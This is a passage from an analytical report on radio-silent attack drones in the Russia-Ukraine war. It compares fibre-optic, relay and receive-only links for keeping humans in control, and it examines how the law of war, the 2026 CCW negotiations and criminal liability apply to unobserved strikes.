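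A cable often gives a better picture than radio, because a radio picture tends to break up with interference just before impact. Braszko says that clearer images help pilots tell real vehicles from inflatable decoys. They should also help a pilot notice a child near the vehicle, and the crew can keep a recording that an investigator could later request. A cable can therefore give a human more control than radio does, but this only helps prevent a pilot's mistakes, not deliberate attacks on civilians.

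These drones have moved beyond niche use. *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine* (Sutea, 2026) dates their first large-scale use to August 2024, when Russia attacked Ukrainian troops in Kursk who depended on a single supply route. Ukraine has since approved more than 80 designs of its own. The 70 per cent share in Ukraine's National Guard is up from about a fifth, according to Vivdych. US Marines evaluated fibre-optic drones in California in January 2026 (*Counter-UAS*, Inside Unmanned Systems), and the first clear sign of their use in Lebanon came that April (*How fibre-optic drones are reshaping warfare*, Al Majalla).

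The reach of fiber-optic drones has grown quickly. During the fighting in Kursk, CEPA put the cable's length at up to 10 kilometres, with newer models going further. By February 2026, Sutea was describing strikes at over 30 kilometres and a Ukrainian model that could reach about 40. The Ukrainian company Ptashka Drones announced its first hits with 50-kilometre reels on 7 December 2025 and three weeks later released combat video of hits on a tank, other vehicles and soldiers, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian drones fly 50 km on fiber optic cable*. The distance is the manufacturer's claim, and "up to 50 km" leaves unclear how far each drone flew. By November 2026, a Chinese company was selling reels of 70, 80 and 100 kilometres in Russia, as Safronov (2026) reports in *Chinese Company Sells Optical Fiber for Drones Up to 100 km Long*, though this doesn't show that any drone has hit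 a target at the full length of one.

Russia also flies the Molniya, the type of drone that hit the gas station in Zaporizhzhia, by cable. In October 2025 the Institute for the Study of War relayed Russian bloggers' claims of ranges between 20 and 40 kilometres. A year later Serhii Beskrestnov, who advises Ukraine's president on defence technology, said that Russia had stepped up its use of the cable version in several areas, at ranges of up to 30 kilometres. NV's *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming* (2026) quotes him as saying that the first attempts had not become widespread. A crew in July 2026 may therefore have had no cable version available, but the people who decide what Russia builds knew that a pilot could control a Molniya without radio.

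### What the cable costs

A spool adds weight. Safronov notes that a longer cable can make a drone slower and less agile and leave less room for explosives.

Sources disagree about how easily the cable snags. Braszko reports that fast drones release it without tangling, even in forests. Al Majalla considers the drones poorly suited to forests and dense cities, where cables catch on trees, buildings and power lines. The drone's flight path may partly explain the disagreement, since Braszko also warns that cables tangle or break when a drone circles objects. Cables therefore suit a drone that flies fairly directly to a target better than one that has to search for a target, as many autonomous weapons are designed to do.

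The cable can also reveal the crew's position. CEPA describes a Ukrainian unit that followed cables back to a Russian drone base and struck it. Braszko adds that cables glint in the light, that several running from one position make it obvious, and that equipment near the operator can leak a little radio energy, though this is very hard to detect. So a cable reduces the danger to the pilot without removing it. An enemy with direction-finding equipment can locate a radio while the pilot is using it. Someone usually has to find a cable and follow it, but the cable stays in place after the pilot has stopped flying.

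A cable does not save labour either. *Defining Autonomy* estimates that a strike by one small piloted drone takes three to six people, including a pilot, someone watching the sensor feeds, an engineer and a commander who decides whether to engage. An army that wants 100 such drones in the air at once needs 100 pilots, whether they use radio or cable.

Cable also costs more than a computer. The Chinese company charges 300 yuan per kilometre, so 30 kilometres would cost about $1,350, while the Nvidia computer in the autonomous Molniya costs a few hundred dollars. If these prices are typical, replacing the cable with a computer would save roughly $1,000 a drone, plus the pilot's time. For 100,000 drones a month, that would be $100 million a month. Supply matters too. Ukrainian strikes shut down Russia's only optical fibre factory, and Safronov cites a report that China supplied more than 500,000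 kilometres of cable in August 2025. Even if all of it had gone into drones, it would have filled only about 25,000 reels of 20 kilometres.

An army may have good reasons to save money and pilots, but those reasons are separate from the claim that a drone linked to a human operator can't survive.

### Listening without answering

Submarines show how a receive-only link works. A submarine carrying nuclear missiles hides partly by not transmitting, but it must still be able to receive orders, so navies broadcast to submarines at very low radio frequencies, which penetrate some way into seawater. The sender on land doesn't need to know where the submarine is, and the crew can use codes to check that an order is genuine. The submarine doesn't reply, so the sender can't be sure the message arrived.

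A silent weapon could carry a receiver in the same way. Someone would have to transmit the recall, but a powerful station far behind the front could do it, and the crew that launched the weapon could stay silent. One broadcast could reach hundreds of weapons, so recall doesn't require a pilot for each one.

Suppose a commander sends 20 silent drones to search a road for armoured vehicles. Half an hour later, headquarters learns that aid workers are about to bring a convoy of evacuees down the same road. A single recall order turns all 20 drones back. Headquarters could send the same order after a ceasefire, or after someone finds a fault in the recognition software.

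If there were no convoy, but one of the drones mistook an ambulance for an armoured carrier, headquarters wouldn't know about the mistake because the drone sends no picture, so nobody would order a recall. A scout watching from a hill might report the ambulance, but couldn't tell which vehicle the drone had chosen. The commander could only call off every drone nearby and hope that the order arrived in time.

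Recall therefore preserves control over whether a mission continues, but not over whether a particular target is the right one. It is still useful because much of what can go wrong during a long flight affects the whole mission, and people elsewhere may well hear about it first.

The protection that recall offers also depends on what the weapon does when it receives no signal. If it strikes unless someone calls it back, jamming aimed at other drones may block the order that would have saved the convoy. If it strikes only while it keeps receiving a permission signal, jamming stops it from striking, but the enemy can then disable every such weapon in the area. The first rule may be tolerable against warships in open sea. Near a town, the second is much easier to justify, and an army that can't accept having its weapons disabled this way should probably use something else there.

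### Shorter, narrower and fainter signals

A weapon can also limit its transmissions without stopping them. Engineers make signals harder to detect by shortening them, pointing them in a narrow beam, lowering their power or spreading them over many frequencies. None of these methods guarantees that the enemy will miss the signal. German submarines in the Second World War sent their reports as very short coded messages, and Allied direction finders still got bearings on some of them.

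DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, reports that Ukrainian signals intelligence found the ground stations linking Russian operators to the long-range drones used against Ukrainian cities, even though the stations used directional antennas. But these stations were easy to detect because their high-powered antennas stood on fixed towers 70 to 90 metres tall. Their discovery is weak evidence of how often anyone would detect a small drone sending one picture. Armed forces keep the detection rates of their quietest links secret, so the public evidence doesn't show whether such links are safe enough.

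The US research agency DARPA tried to work around this difficulty in the 2010s. Its programme CODE, short for Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment, developed software for groups of drones that would work together where interference made remote piloting impossible. The link of 50 kilobits per second that Scharre described was CODE's. Sending one snapshot every two seconds, it could carry 100 kilobits per picture, enough for a coarse image.

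If ten drones shared that link equally, each could send a picture every 20 seconds. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 550 metres in that time. A human could therefore follow roughly what the group was doing and check a parked vehicle, but couldn't steer a drone round a pedestrian. The same link could serve more drones if each stayed silent until it found a possible target, sent one picture and waited for an answer. In Atherton's description, the pilot becomes a supervisor who exchanges short messages with machines.

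This arrangement also puts most of the risk of detection on the drone, which has no crew, rather than on the people who review its picture. The drone has to send that picture, which takes far more data than a reply of yes or no. The reviewers need only a receiver until they answer, and their answer can come from a distant transmitter. The drawback is that a moving target may be gone before the answer arrives.

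A more common compromise in Ukraine is "last mile" autonomy, in which the pilot still picks the target and the drone flies only the last 100 to 1,000 metres alone, according to DroneXL (2026). At 100 kilometres an hour this takes 4 to 36 seconds, so the pilot's judgement is at most about half a minute old when the drone hits.

If farmers enter a field once every ten hours on average, the chance that one has arrived since anyone last looked falls from about 39 per cent after five hours to 0.1 per cent after 36 seconds. On a street where someone new walks past every minute on average, the chance after 36 seconds is about 45 per cent, but a handover at 100 metres would cut it to about 6 per cent. This compromise protects better against jamming than against detection, because a pilot using radio has already been transmitting for most of the flight.

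### Passing the signal along

Relays extend a link beyond the range of one radio. Moroziuk describes a Russian jet-powered drone striking a business centre in Kyiv while a second drone circled nearly three kilometres above it. According to Beskrestnov, the second drone relayed the control signals and video while filming the attack. Michael Bohnert, a researcher at the RAND think tank, compares such a chain to a line of people passing buckets to a fire.

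The attack counts against the claim that a drone must go silent to get through. It succeeded even though drones in the chain were transmitting over one of the most heavily defended cities in Ukraine. The operators may not have been in much danger either, because a pilot doesn't have to sit beside the antenna, though anyone working near a relay tower is at risk. NV's *Ukraine warns of Russian drones using relay networks for long-range attacks* reports that a group of about 40 operators and engineers based in Alabuga, deep inside Russia, is responsible for deploying the technology.

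Each relay adds delay, and Beskrestnov thinks the system works best with two or three. According to dev.ua, a Ukrainian technology news site, delayed video makes fast-moving targets harder to hit under manual control but matters less for railways, fuel depots and other fixed sites. The delay also means the pilot sees a pedestrian slightly late.

Satellites can replace the chain of relays if their owner agrees. Moroziuk reports that Russia turned to relays after SpaceX blocked its forces' unauthorised Starlink terminals in February 2026. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, writes that in November new speed restrictions on Starshield, SpaceX's military service, reportedly caused every Ukrainian mission that used it to fail. An army that depends on someone else's satellites has a good reason to want weapons that can finish a task alone, but not to keep a working link switched off.

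### Letting a human back in

In the Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop*, law professor Eric Talbot Jensen and law student Carolyn Sharp accept that autonomous weapons are coming but propose that states build command pathways into them so that a human can take back control. Their example is the Soviet officer who declined to report an incoming missile attack, although his computers rated the warning as highly reliable. The warning was false, and he judged it correctly because he considered information that the computers lacked.

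Someone who recalls a silent weapon over a receive-only link would also be acting on outside information. Unlike the Soviet officer, who could see what his computers were reporting, that person would know only the plan and any news that had come in since.

Jensen and Sharp expect people to hesitate before overriding a machine that is usually right, so they want armies to train people to intervene when circumstances call for it. They would hold a person responsible for an unjustified override that makes things worse, but excuse a justified one whatever its results. Excusing justified overrides is especially important for silent weapons, because the weapon sends back no pictures and nobody can establish what it would have hit if it had carried on. An inquiry could judge the recall only by the information available when someone ordered it. If officers feared punishment for every wasted mission,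 most would probably let the weapon continue.

The proposal is less convincing in its claim that commanders can't be held responsible for what a weapon does wrong if they can't turn it off. Taken literally, this would let commanders escape responsibility by choosing a weapon without a receiver. It is more sensible to hold them responsible for that choice, at least where a version with a receiver was available.

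American policy may be moving towards requiring that people be able to intervene after launch. *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, and named "controllability", the ability to monitor what a system does and take corrective action, as a requirement for military AI. A silent weapon with a receive-only link allows some corrective action but no monitoring, and one without any link allows neither during the flight.

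A weapon's speed limits what human re-entry can achieve. An essay from the Modern War Institute warns that the gap between a machine's reasoning and its action is collapsing. If a drone searches for an hour and strikes two seconds after recognising a vehicle, a human has no time to recall it after recognition but can still intervene during the search.

### Which missions face the choice

The options differ in what they leave a human able to do, and in how far or how widely an army can use them.

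| Option | Transmits by radio? | Human sees the target? | Human approves it? | Recall possible? | Range or scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct radio control | Yes, throughout | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually within a dozen miles for small drones; one pilot each |
| Fibre-optic cable | No, apart from faint leakage | Yes, to the end | Yes | Yes, unless the cable breaks | 30 to 50 km reported; one pilot each |
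| Relay chain | Yes, from several places | Yes, with a delay | Yes | Yes | As far as Kyiv; weaker against fast-moving targets |
| Brief pictures over a quiet link | Yes, for moments | In still images | Yes, if the answer arrives in time | Yes, if the weapon keeps listening | One person may supervise several |
| Pilot chooses, software finishes | Until the handover, if by radio | Until the handover | Yes | Not if the link is gone | Software flies the last 100 to 1,000 m |
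| Receive-only link | No | No | No | Yes, if the order gets through | Long range; many weapons at once |
| No link | No | No | No | No | Limited by fuel and navigation |

The trade-off largely disappears for a single drone attacking a known target within about 30 kilometres, over ground where a cable won't snag, because the crew can watch the strike without using radio. The trade-off is also smaller for bridges, depots and other fixed targets at longer range. A person can choose the exact target before launch and send a weapon that flies to its coordinates, so the machine doesn't have to choose, but nobody will see whether people have moved onto the target since launch.

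For large attacks within a cable's reach, the main obstacle to keeping human control is cost. An army could buy the cable and train the pilots, but it may decide that it can't afford to, especially if it is short of soldiers and losing ground. Its case for machine targeting would then rest on a shortage of pilots and money, and critics can fairly ask how much the saving increases the risk to people near the target. They can ask Russia a similar question about attacks on distant cities, since it has shown that it can use relays to keep a human watching as far away as Kyiv.

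The choice is hardest for moving targets far beyond a cable's reach, where an enemy is hunting for transmitters. A missile launcher that drives off after firing may be gone before a picture can pass through several relays and an answer can come back. Meduza reports that Ukraine is testing weapons that select their own targets in occupied Crimea, and distance may be part of the reason. A submarine also faces this choice if it would have to raise an antenna to guide its missile, but the missile could carry a receiver so that a station on land could call it back without the submarine transmitting.

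## What the law of war requires when no one can check the target

The law of war does not expressly require a weapon to have a datalink. An unobserved strike is governed by general rules on how to attack, most of which come from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. Russia and Ukraine are parties to the protocol. The United States and Türkiye are not, but customary law binds them to many of the same duties.

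### Verifying the target

Article 57 of the Protocol requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is military. When choosing weapons and tactics, they must also take feasible precautions to avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians. These duties begin before launch, which supports those who defend prior control. A planner can study photographs, confirm that a column is enemy armour and then send a radio-silent weapon to attack it.

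But what the planner confirmed before launch may no longer be true when the weapon strikes. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) contrasts the bus with missiles, tanks, military radars and warships, which are military "by nature". A tank is still a tank an hour later, so a check made before launch stays valid for much longer. The ICRC therefore wants states to use autonomous weapons only against objects of this kind.

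A weapon that searches for its own target raises a further difficulty, because the planner has verified a type of object and an area but no particular object. Defenders of such weapons can reply that the whole mission is one attack on the armour in a district, so the planner need only verify that armour is there and that the software recognises it. That argument is plausible in open country, but in a town it conflicts with Article 51, which forbids bombardments that treat several clearly separate military targets among civilians as one.

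Article 52 also requires attackers to presume, when in doubt, that a house, school or other normally civilian object is not serving the enemy. Whoever sets how closely an object must match a target profile before a drone strikes is therefore deciding how much doubt to tolerate, and should take legal advice before accepting the manufacturer's default.

### Calling off the attack

Article 57 also requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack "if it becomes apparent" that the target is not military, that it has special protection, or that the civilian harm would be excessive, but it doesn't say to whom this must be apparent. On a lenient reading, the duty never arises while a silent weapon is in the air, because nothing becomes apparent to anyone, as with an artillery shell in flight. On a strict reading, an army violates the same article's requirement of "constant care" to spare civilians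 if it chooses a weapon that prevents it from learning such facts after launch.

The lenient reading of the duty to call off an attack seems right for a shell that lands within a minute. It is harder to accept for a drone that searches for an hour, because headquarters may learn of a new danger in that time without hearing from the drone. Once headquarters hears that an aid convoy is on the road, the danger is apparent to someone, and only the drone's lack of a receiver prevents that person from acting. A receive-only link therefore matters more to this duty than to any other, and abort conditions loaded before launch can fulfil it only in part.

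### Sparing those who surrender

Article 41 protects anyone whom an attacker recognises, or should recognise in the circumstances, as out of the fight. This includes people who clearly show that they want to surrender and those whose wounds have left them helpless, as long as they don't keep fighting or try to escape. Defenders of radio-silent weapons can argue that nobody is present to recognise a surrender, so nobody breaks the rule. Critics can answer that the word "should" holds attackers to a standard even when they have chosen not to watch the target.

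The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons aimed at people would not create a significant risk of violations. It mentions wounded and surrendering soldiers, and the ban on denying quarter, which means ordering that there be no survivors or fighting on that basis. A drone's failure to detect a white flag does not amount to such an order, but the drones near Bakhmut reportedly had instructions to destroy everything they encountered. Those instructions come uncomfortably close to denying quarter unless the planners had left the soldiers there some way to surrender.

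Human control before launch helps least with the duty to spare people who surrender. A receive-only link hardly helps either, because headquarters would rarely hear of a surrender in time. This strengthens the case for aiming radio-silent weapons only at equipment. The ICRC proposes a complete ban on autonomous weapons triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, a phrase also used in the treaty banning anti-personnel mines.

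### Reviewing the weapon

Article 36 requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether the law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers can make this determination before launch. For most silent weapons, they will find that the law prohibits use in some circumstances but not all, so the useful part of the review is the list of conditions under which commanders may use the weapon.

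Reviewers will have to estimate the weapon's error rate mostly from tests, since unobserved strikes add little evidence. A review can also go out of date. The *Rolling text* (2025) of the UN expert group on autonomous weapons (GGE on LAWS) called for a new review whenever a modification significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects or engages targets. A software update could easily have that effect.

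### Whether danger makes checking unfeasible

The legal case for the survivability argument depends on the word "feasible". Additional Protocol I doesn't define it, but the 1996 protocol on mines and booby traps defines feasible precautions as those that are practicable in the circumstances, "including humanitarian and military considerations". Proponents can therefore argue that attackers have to check a target only as far as is practicable, and that checking by datalink isn't practicable if it shows the enemy where to shoot. On this argument, a commander who has done everything possible before launch has done what the law requires.

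This argument is stronger than its moral version in one respect, because losing a drone or its mission is a military consideration.

NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999 is a partial precedent. NATO aircraft generally flew above 15,000 feet to stay out of reach of air defences, which made it harder for pilots to see what they were attacking. Near Djakovica, they bombed a convoy of refugees, killing around 70 people. A committee that reviewed the campaign for the prosecutor of the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal found nothing inherently unlawful in flying that high, though commanders still had to take practicable measures to tell civilians from soldiers. It thought the crews could have benefited from a closer look at the convoy, but didn't recommend a criminal investigation.

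So the law lets attackers accept a worse view of the target to protect their crews. But the committee noted that the attack stopped as soon as the crews became aware of civilians. Nobody can stop an attack this way if the weapon is radio-silent and has no other link.

An attacker's choice of radio silence matters because the law requires feasible precautions when selecting a weapon. Critics usually reply to proponents that the attacker can't use silence as an excuse because it chose to be silent, but this argument is incomplete, since flying at 15,000 feet was also a choice. If the army could have used a cable, a relay or a scout to check the target without the danger of transmitting by radio, that danger doesn't excuse its failure to check. If it had no such alternative, the proponents are right that it did not have to check by datalink.

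A strike does not become lawful just because checking the target was not feasible. Feasibility limits how hard an attacker must look, but the ban on attacks that aren't directed at a specific military target has no exception for cases where looking was too dangerous. A commander who can't check must decide from what is already known. Sometimes that is enough, and the missing radio link then breaks no rule. Otherwise, the commander must hold fire. This seems the best reply to the feasibility argument, though it does not rule out all use of radio-silent weapons.

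A duty to hold fire rewards an enemy who hunts transmitters and parks its vehicles among civilians, and it could severely harm an army that is losing. Proponents may object to the duty for this reason, but attackers already face this kind of disadvantage under the Protocol. Under Article 51, an attacker must still take precautions for civilians when the enemy unlawfully uses them as shields.

### A warship on the open sea and a vehicle in a village

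Suppose an anti-ship missile and an attack drone use the same recognition software, and neither transmits. The software recognises 90 per cent of military targets and wrongly flags 1 per cent of civilian ships and vehicles. One warship is sailing among four merchant ships, and one military vehicle is parked in a village with 200 civilian cars, vans and tractors. All these numbers are invented.

| | Open sea | Village |
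|---|---|---|
| Expected correct flags | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Expected false flags | 0.04 | 2 |
| Share of flags that are correct | about 96% | about 31% |
| Share if a human catches nine in ten false flags | over 99% | about 82% |

The software is equally good in both places, but more than two-thirds of what it flags in the village is civilian because the village has many more civilian objects to misidentify. Assuming the human never rejects a genuine target, the human check adds about 4 percentage points at sea and about 50 in the village.

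At sea, then, a modest danger to a submarine's crew could make it reasonable to skip the check. For operations at sea, Article 57 requires "all reasonable precautions", which commentators tend to read as slightly less demanding than "all feasible" ones. A hospital ship might still enter the area, and the missile won't detect that a warship has lowered its flag to surrender, so the search should be short and the missile should preferably carry a receiver. With those limits, the strike could well be lawful. It would also resemble current practice. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) describes existing uses against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and often with human supervision.

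The strike in the village is unlawful however much danger the drone's crew faces, because someone who knows that most of the flagged vehicles are civilian can't claim to be directing the attack at a military target. Even with the human check, nearly one flagged vehicle in five would be civilian, so an operator would need more information before approving most strikes.

The verification problem would be much smaller if the software wrongly flagged only one civilian vehicle in 10,000, because about 98 per cent of its flags in the village would then be correct even without a human check. But Article 57 also forbids attacks likely to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain, and a program that correctly identifies an armoured vehicle may not detect the children playing next to it.

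A scout could watch the village and report that a particular vehicle is military and has nobody near it. A radio-silent weapon that reliably flew to that vehicle might then be lawful, but the scout would have chosen the target.

### What the ICRC and China would require

The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to regulate the rest. Its official Laurent Gisel stressed in August 2026 that it isn't asking for a ban on all autonomous weapons, according to Al-Monitor (2026). For the weapons it would still allow, the ICRC's (2021) position would limit their targets, the time and area in which they operate, and the situations in which armies use them. It would also require that humans can supervise them effectively, and can intervene and deactivate them in time.

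A silent weapon with no other link plainly fails this test, even if it attacks only tanks. A receive-only link would let people deactivate the weapon, but nobody can effectively supervise a weapon without knowing what it is doing. A weapon with such a link would probably pass only if someone else was watching the area and could contact headquarters quickly.

China took a different approach in a 2022 working paper for the UN expert group, which divided autonomous weapons into unacceptable and acceptable ones. Unacceptable weapons are lethal, operate without human intervention throughout the task, cannot be terminated once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. The natural reading is that a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable. On that reading, a drone that nobody can recall, but that attacks only tanks and has fixed software, would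 not count as unacceptable.

The drone would not be acceptable either, because China's paper reserves that label for weapons that humans can suspend at any time and that can comply with the law. Adding a receiver could make it acceptable, as long as the recall order reliably got through. China's paper is thus stricter on silent weapons than its list of unacceptable features suggests, but it doesn't propose banning drones that fall between the two categories.

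### The expert group's "and/or"

The UN expert group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty that includes the mines protocol. The group began its 2026 sessions with a draft from December 2025. Under that draft, states would ensure that people can deactivate autonomous weapons in a timely manner "and/or" that the weapons can destroy, deactivate or neutralise themselves. Because of the "and/or", a silent weapon with no receiver could meet this requirement if it had a self-destruct timer.

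Self-destruct rules have a long history in weapons that nobody can recall. A 1907 Hague convention required torpedoes to become harmless if they missed, and drifting mines to become harmless within an hour of the layer losing control of them. This makes sense for a torpedo because the worry is that a passing ship will hit it later. A drone's self-destruct timer likewise protects people who come along after the mission, but not people the drone mistakes for soldiers during it.

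The draft also calls for limits on targets, duration, area and the number of engagements, which amount to prior control. It requires "context-appropriate human judgement and control", but that phrase is open to wide interpretation. Türkiye told the group in September that references to control should not be read as requiring constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use.

The definition of an autonomous weapon may exclude some radio-silent weapons. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the 3 September session, the chair holds the definition back for further work. In a later United Nations transcript, the chair explains that a "specific group of targets" means one the attackers have identified themselves, such as a particular formation. The definition seems to exclude a weapon sent against such a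 group, but it covers one that picks its own targets from a class of objects, which would probably include a drone that chose among propane tanks.

The group adopted its final report by consensus that week. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the text affirms the need for human control and judgement, but that states including Russia and the United States insisted on weaker wording. The text no longer refers to ethics, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. The chair had tried to keep the disputed technical terms by defining them.

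Those cuts matter a great deal for silent weapons. If nobody can intervene during the flight, people near the target depend on the weapon behaving as it did in tests, so its predictability and reliability are most of their protection. In August, the ICRC had called the requirements for both essential. Traceability might have encouraged states to keep some record of what a weapon did. Human Rights Watch does not list the deactivation measure among the cuts.

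### Five seconds for a human

Pentagon policy requires only "appropriate" human judgement, and some Americans want Congress to set a firmer minimum. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a law giving a human at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. It bases the figure on research suggesting that people need about three seconds to form even a basic picture of a situation, and that extra time helps up to about seven. Commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, provided Congress was notified, and urgent defensive systems would be exempt.

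A silent weapon can't signal that it is about to strike, so it would need a waiver for any attack outside the defensive exemption. A receive-only link wouldn't change this, because the human wouldn't know when the five seconds had started. A drone could wait five seconds before striking, but the delay would be pointless with nobody watching.

ARI accepts that lost communications are the strongest operational reason to remove the human, but thinks these cases also carry the greatest risk of a fatal error, because nobody can step in. The proposal's effect on silent weapons will therefore probably depend on when commanders may use the waiver. If they may use it whenever they expect the enemy to locate them by their signals, it will cover most missions for which anyone wants such a weapon.

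In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, argues that talk of a human in the loop sets no standard for how much the human must contribute and ignores the people involved earlier. DiNapoli instead proposes meaningful human control, exercised by various means at different stages of developing and using a weapon. This approach could permit the use of a radio-silent missile against a warship if its users had prepared well enough.

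That flexibility seems better suited to the two cases above. Five seconds of human attention would add little to the strike at sea, and might be far too little for an operator trying to identify the owner of a van in a village. But a fixed minimum is much easier to check than a standard like "meaningful", and an army under pressure will find it harder to reinterpret.

| Proposal | Would it permit a silent weapon with no link? | Would a receive-only link be enough? |
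|---|---|---|
| ICRC | No | Probably not, unless someone else watches the target |
| China's 2022 paper | Unclear: neither acceptable nor necessarily unacceptable | Yes, if people can suspend the weapon at any time and it can follow the law |
| UN expert group's December 2025 draft | Yes, with a self-destruct or similar mechanism and tight limits | Yes, with tight limits |
| ARI | Only with a waiver or for urgent defence | No, the same exceptions apply |

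### The Geneva conference of November 2026

None of these proposals is binding. The CCW's 128 member states had a chance to start turning the expert group's work into a treaty at their review conference in Geneva, which ended on 21 November 2026. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count midway through the conference, but Jurist, a legal news service, says the 98 either support such an instrument or are open to negotiating one. In September, Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, 70 of them CCW members. Those 70 would have been enough to win a vote, but the CCW decides by consensus, so a single state can block a decision.

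According to Jurist, the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons and raised procedural objections. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text shrank on the last night. Supporters of a treaty first stopped insisting on a binding protocol. At about two in the morning, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions, and by half past three both had been removed.

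States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The expert group will work on it in 2027 and 2028, and only afterwards will states decide whether to make it binding. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a "significant step forward". Løvold thinks that states serious about binding rules will now have to pursue them elsewhere.

Existing law is enough for some cases. Additional Protocol I already prohibits the strike in the village and may well permit the one at sea. It is much less clear about a drone searching farmland for an hour, where lawyers can disagree about what was feasible, what became apparent and what the attacker should have recognised. New rules could settle some of these disagreements, for example by requiring a receiver on any weapon that searches for more than a few minutes.

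Supporters could write such a rule without Russia or the United States, as other states did when they went outside the CCW to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997. Those states produced a treaty within about a year, but neither country has joined it.

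## Who can be held liable after an unobserved strike

An attack can violate the law of war without anyone having committed a crime. Criminal courts usually convict individuals only for serious violations, and only if they had a guilty state of mind. A radio-silent weapon has no state of mind, so after an unlawful strike a prosecutor has to find a person who acted with a guilty one.

*Mind the Gap* (2015), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, argues that often no one will be liable for what an autonomous weapon does. The weapon could attack civilians or kill surrendering soldiers, which would be a war crime if a human did it on purpose. But the machine can't intend anything, and the people who built, ordered and launched it may not have foreseen what it would do.

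Schmitt (2013), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL*, argues that people can be liable even when no human controls a particular engagement, because humans still program the weapon and decide where to use it. A programmer is liable for setting up the weapon to commit war crimes. An operator is liable for sending a weapon that can't tell civilians from soldiers into a place where the two mix, and a commander is liable for ordering or knowingly allowing this.

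Human Rights Watch and Schmitt disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Human Rights Watch accepts that people who deliberately misuse such a weapon are liable, and Schmitt doesn't identify anyone as liable when a well-tested weapon attacks civilians even though everyone used it sensibly. Crootof (2016), in *War Torts*, calls this the hard case and agrees with Human Rights Watch that nobody is criminally liable for it, but would make the state pay instead of banning the weapon.

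### The person who launched

Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), requires a prosecutor to prove both intent and knowledge unless another provision sets a different test. People intend a consequence if they mean to cause it, or if they know that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". The accused must also know the relevant circumstances, such as that a building is a school. Someone who honestly took the school for a barracks is not guilty of attacking a civilian object, even if a more careful person would have checked.

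Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness, or knowingly taking a serious risk, is enough for liability. In its commentary on Additional Protocol I, the ICRC treats as wilful anyone who, "without being certain of a particular result, accepts the possibility of it happening". The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia took a similar view. An early ICC decision did too, but later ICC judges have required something close to certainty. Zamani's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) relies on one of their judgments, against the Congolese militia leader Germain Katanga, to conclude that Article 30 excludes recklessness. Crootof, by contrast, considers a reckless launch easy to prosecute.

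The dispute matters for silent weapons because whoever launches one almost always knows only that it might hit the wrong target. Suppose each drone has a 2 per cent chance of striking a civilian vehicle. Launching one drone is reckless at most. If an army launches 200, the chance of at least one such strike is about 98 per cent, so whoever orders all the launches knows that a strike on civilians is almost certain. A court would probably still examine each attack separately, since commanders who order weeks of lawful shelling also know that some shells will go astray.

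Schmitt's operator may also be harder to convict at the ICC than Schmitt implies. The Rome Statute doesn't list indiscriminate attack as a separate crime, so the prosecutor would have to argue that sending such a weapon into a town amounts to directing it at civilians.

National courts can go further. American military law, for example, punishes some deaths caused by culpable negligence. The ICRC says in the same commentary that failing to seek precise information deserves at least a disciplinary penalty, which would suit an officer who relied on five-hour-old photographs when newer ones were available. But these cases usually go ahead only if the officer's own army is willing to bring them.

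Radio silence changes what a prosecutor can prove about the person who launched the weapon. A recording from a piloted drone may show that the pilot saw children beside the target and struck anyway, which is about the best evidence of intent. It may also show that the pilot had no time to react. Someone who launches a radio-silent drone can't see who is near the target when it strikes, so there is no last-minute decision to prosecute, and the prosecutor only has evidence of the launcher's state of mind up to the launch.

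Radio silence can also leave the launch crew knowing less about the target than a pilot would. A pilot approaching a gas station would see the pumps and the queue of cars, but a crew loading a mission file may see only coordinates and can plausibly say it believed they marked a military target. The prosecutor would then have to look for whoever chose the coordinates.

Human Rights Watch warns that operators and programmers would blame each other, which would make it hard to prove who gave the orders that led to an attack. Crootof answers that courts sort out such questions of fact all the time. That answer is persuasive only if the court can obtain the mission file and the software.

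### The commander who ordered or allowed it

A commander who orders a crime is liable for it, much like the person who carries it out. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, commanders can also be liable for crimes they did not order, which is known as command responsibility. They are liable for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent them or have the culprits punished.

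Human Rights Watch argues that command responsibility fails when the subordinate is a machine. A machine can't intend a crime and so can't commit one, which leaves no crime for the commander to prevent. The commander may not know what the machine is about to do, nobody can punish it, and nobody controls it if it acts too fast or communications fail. Control over a silent weapon with no receiver ends at launch.

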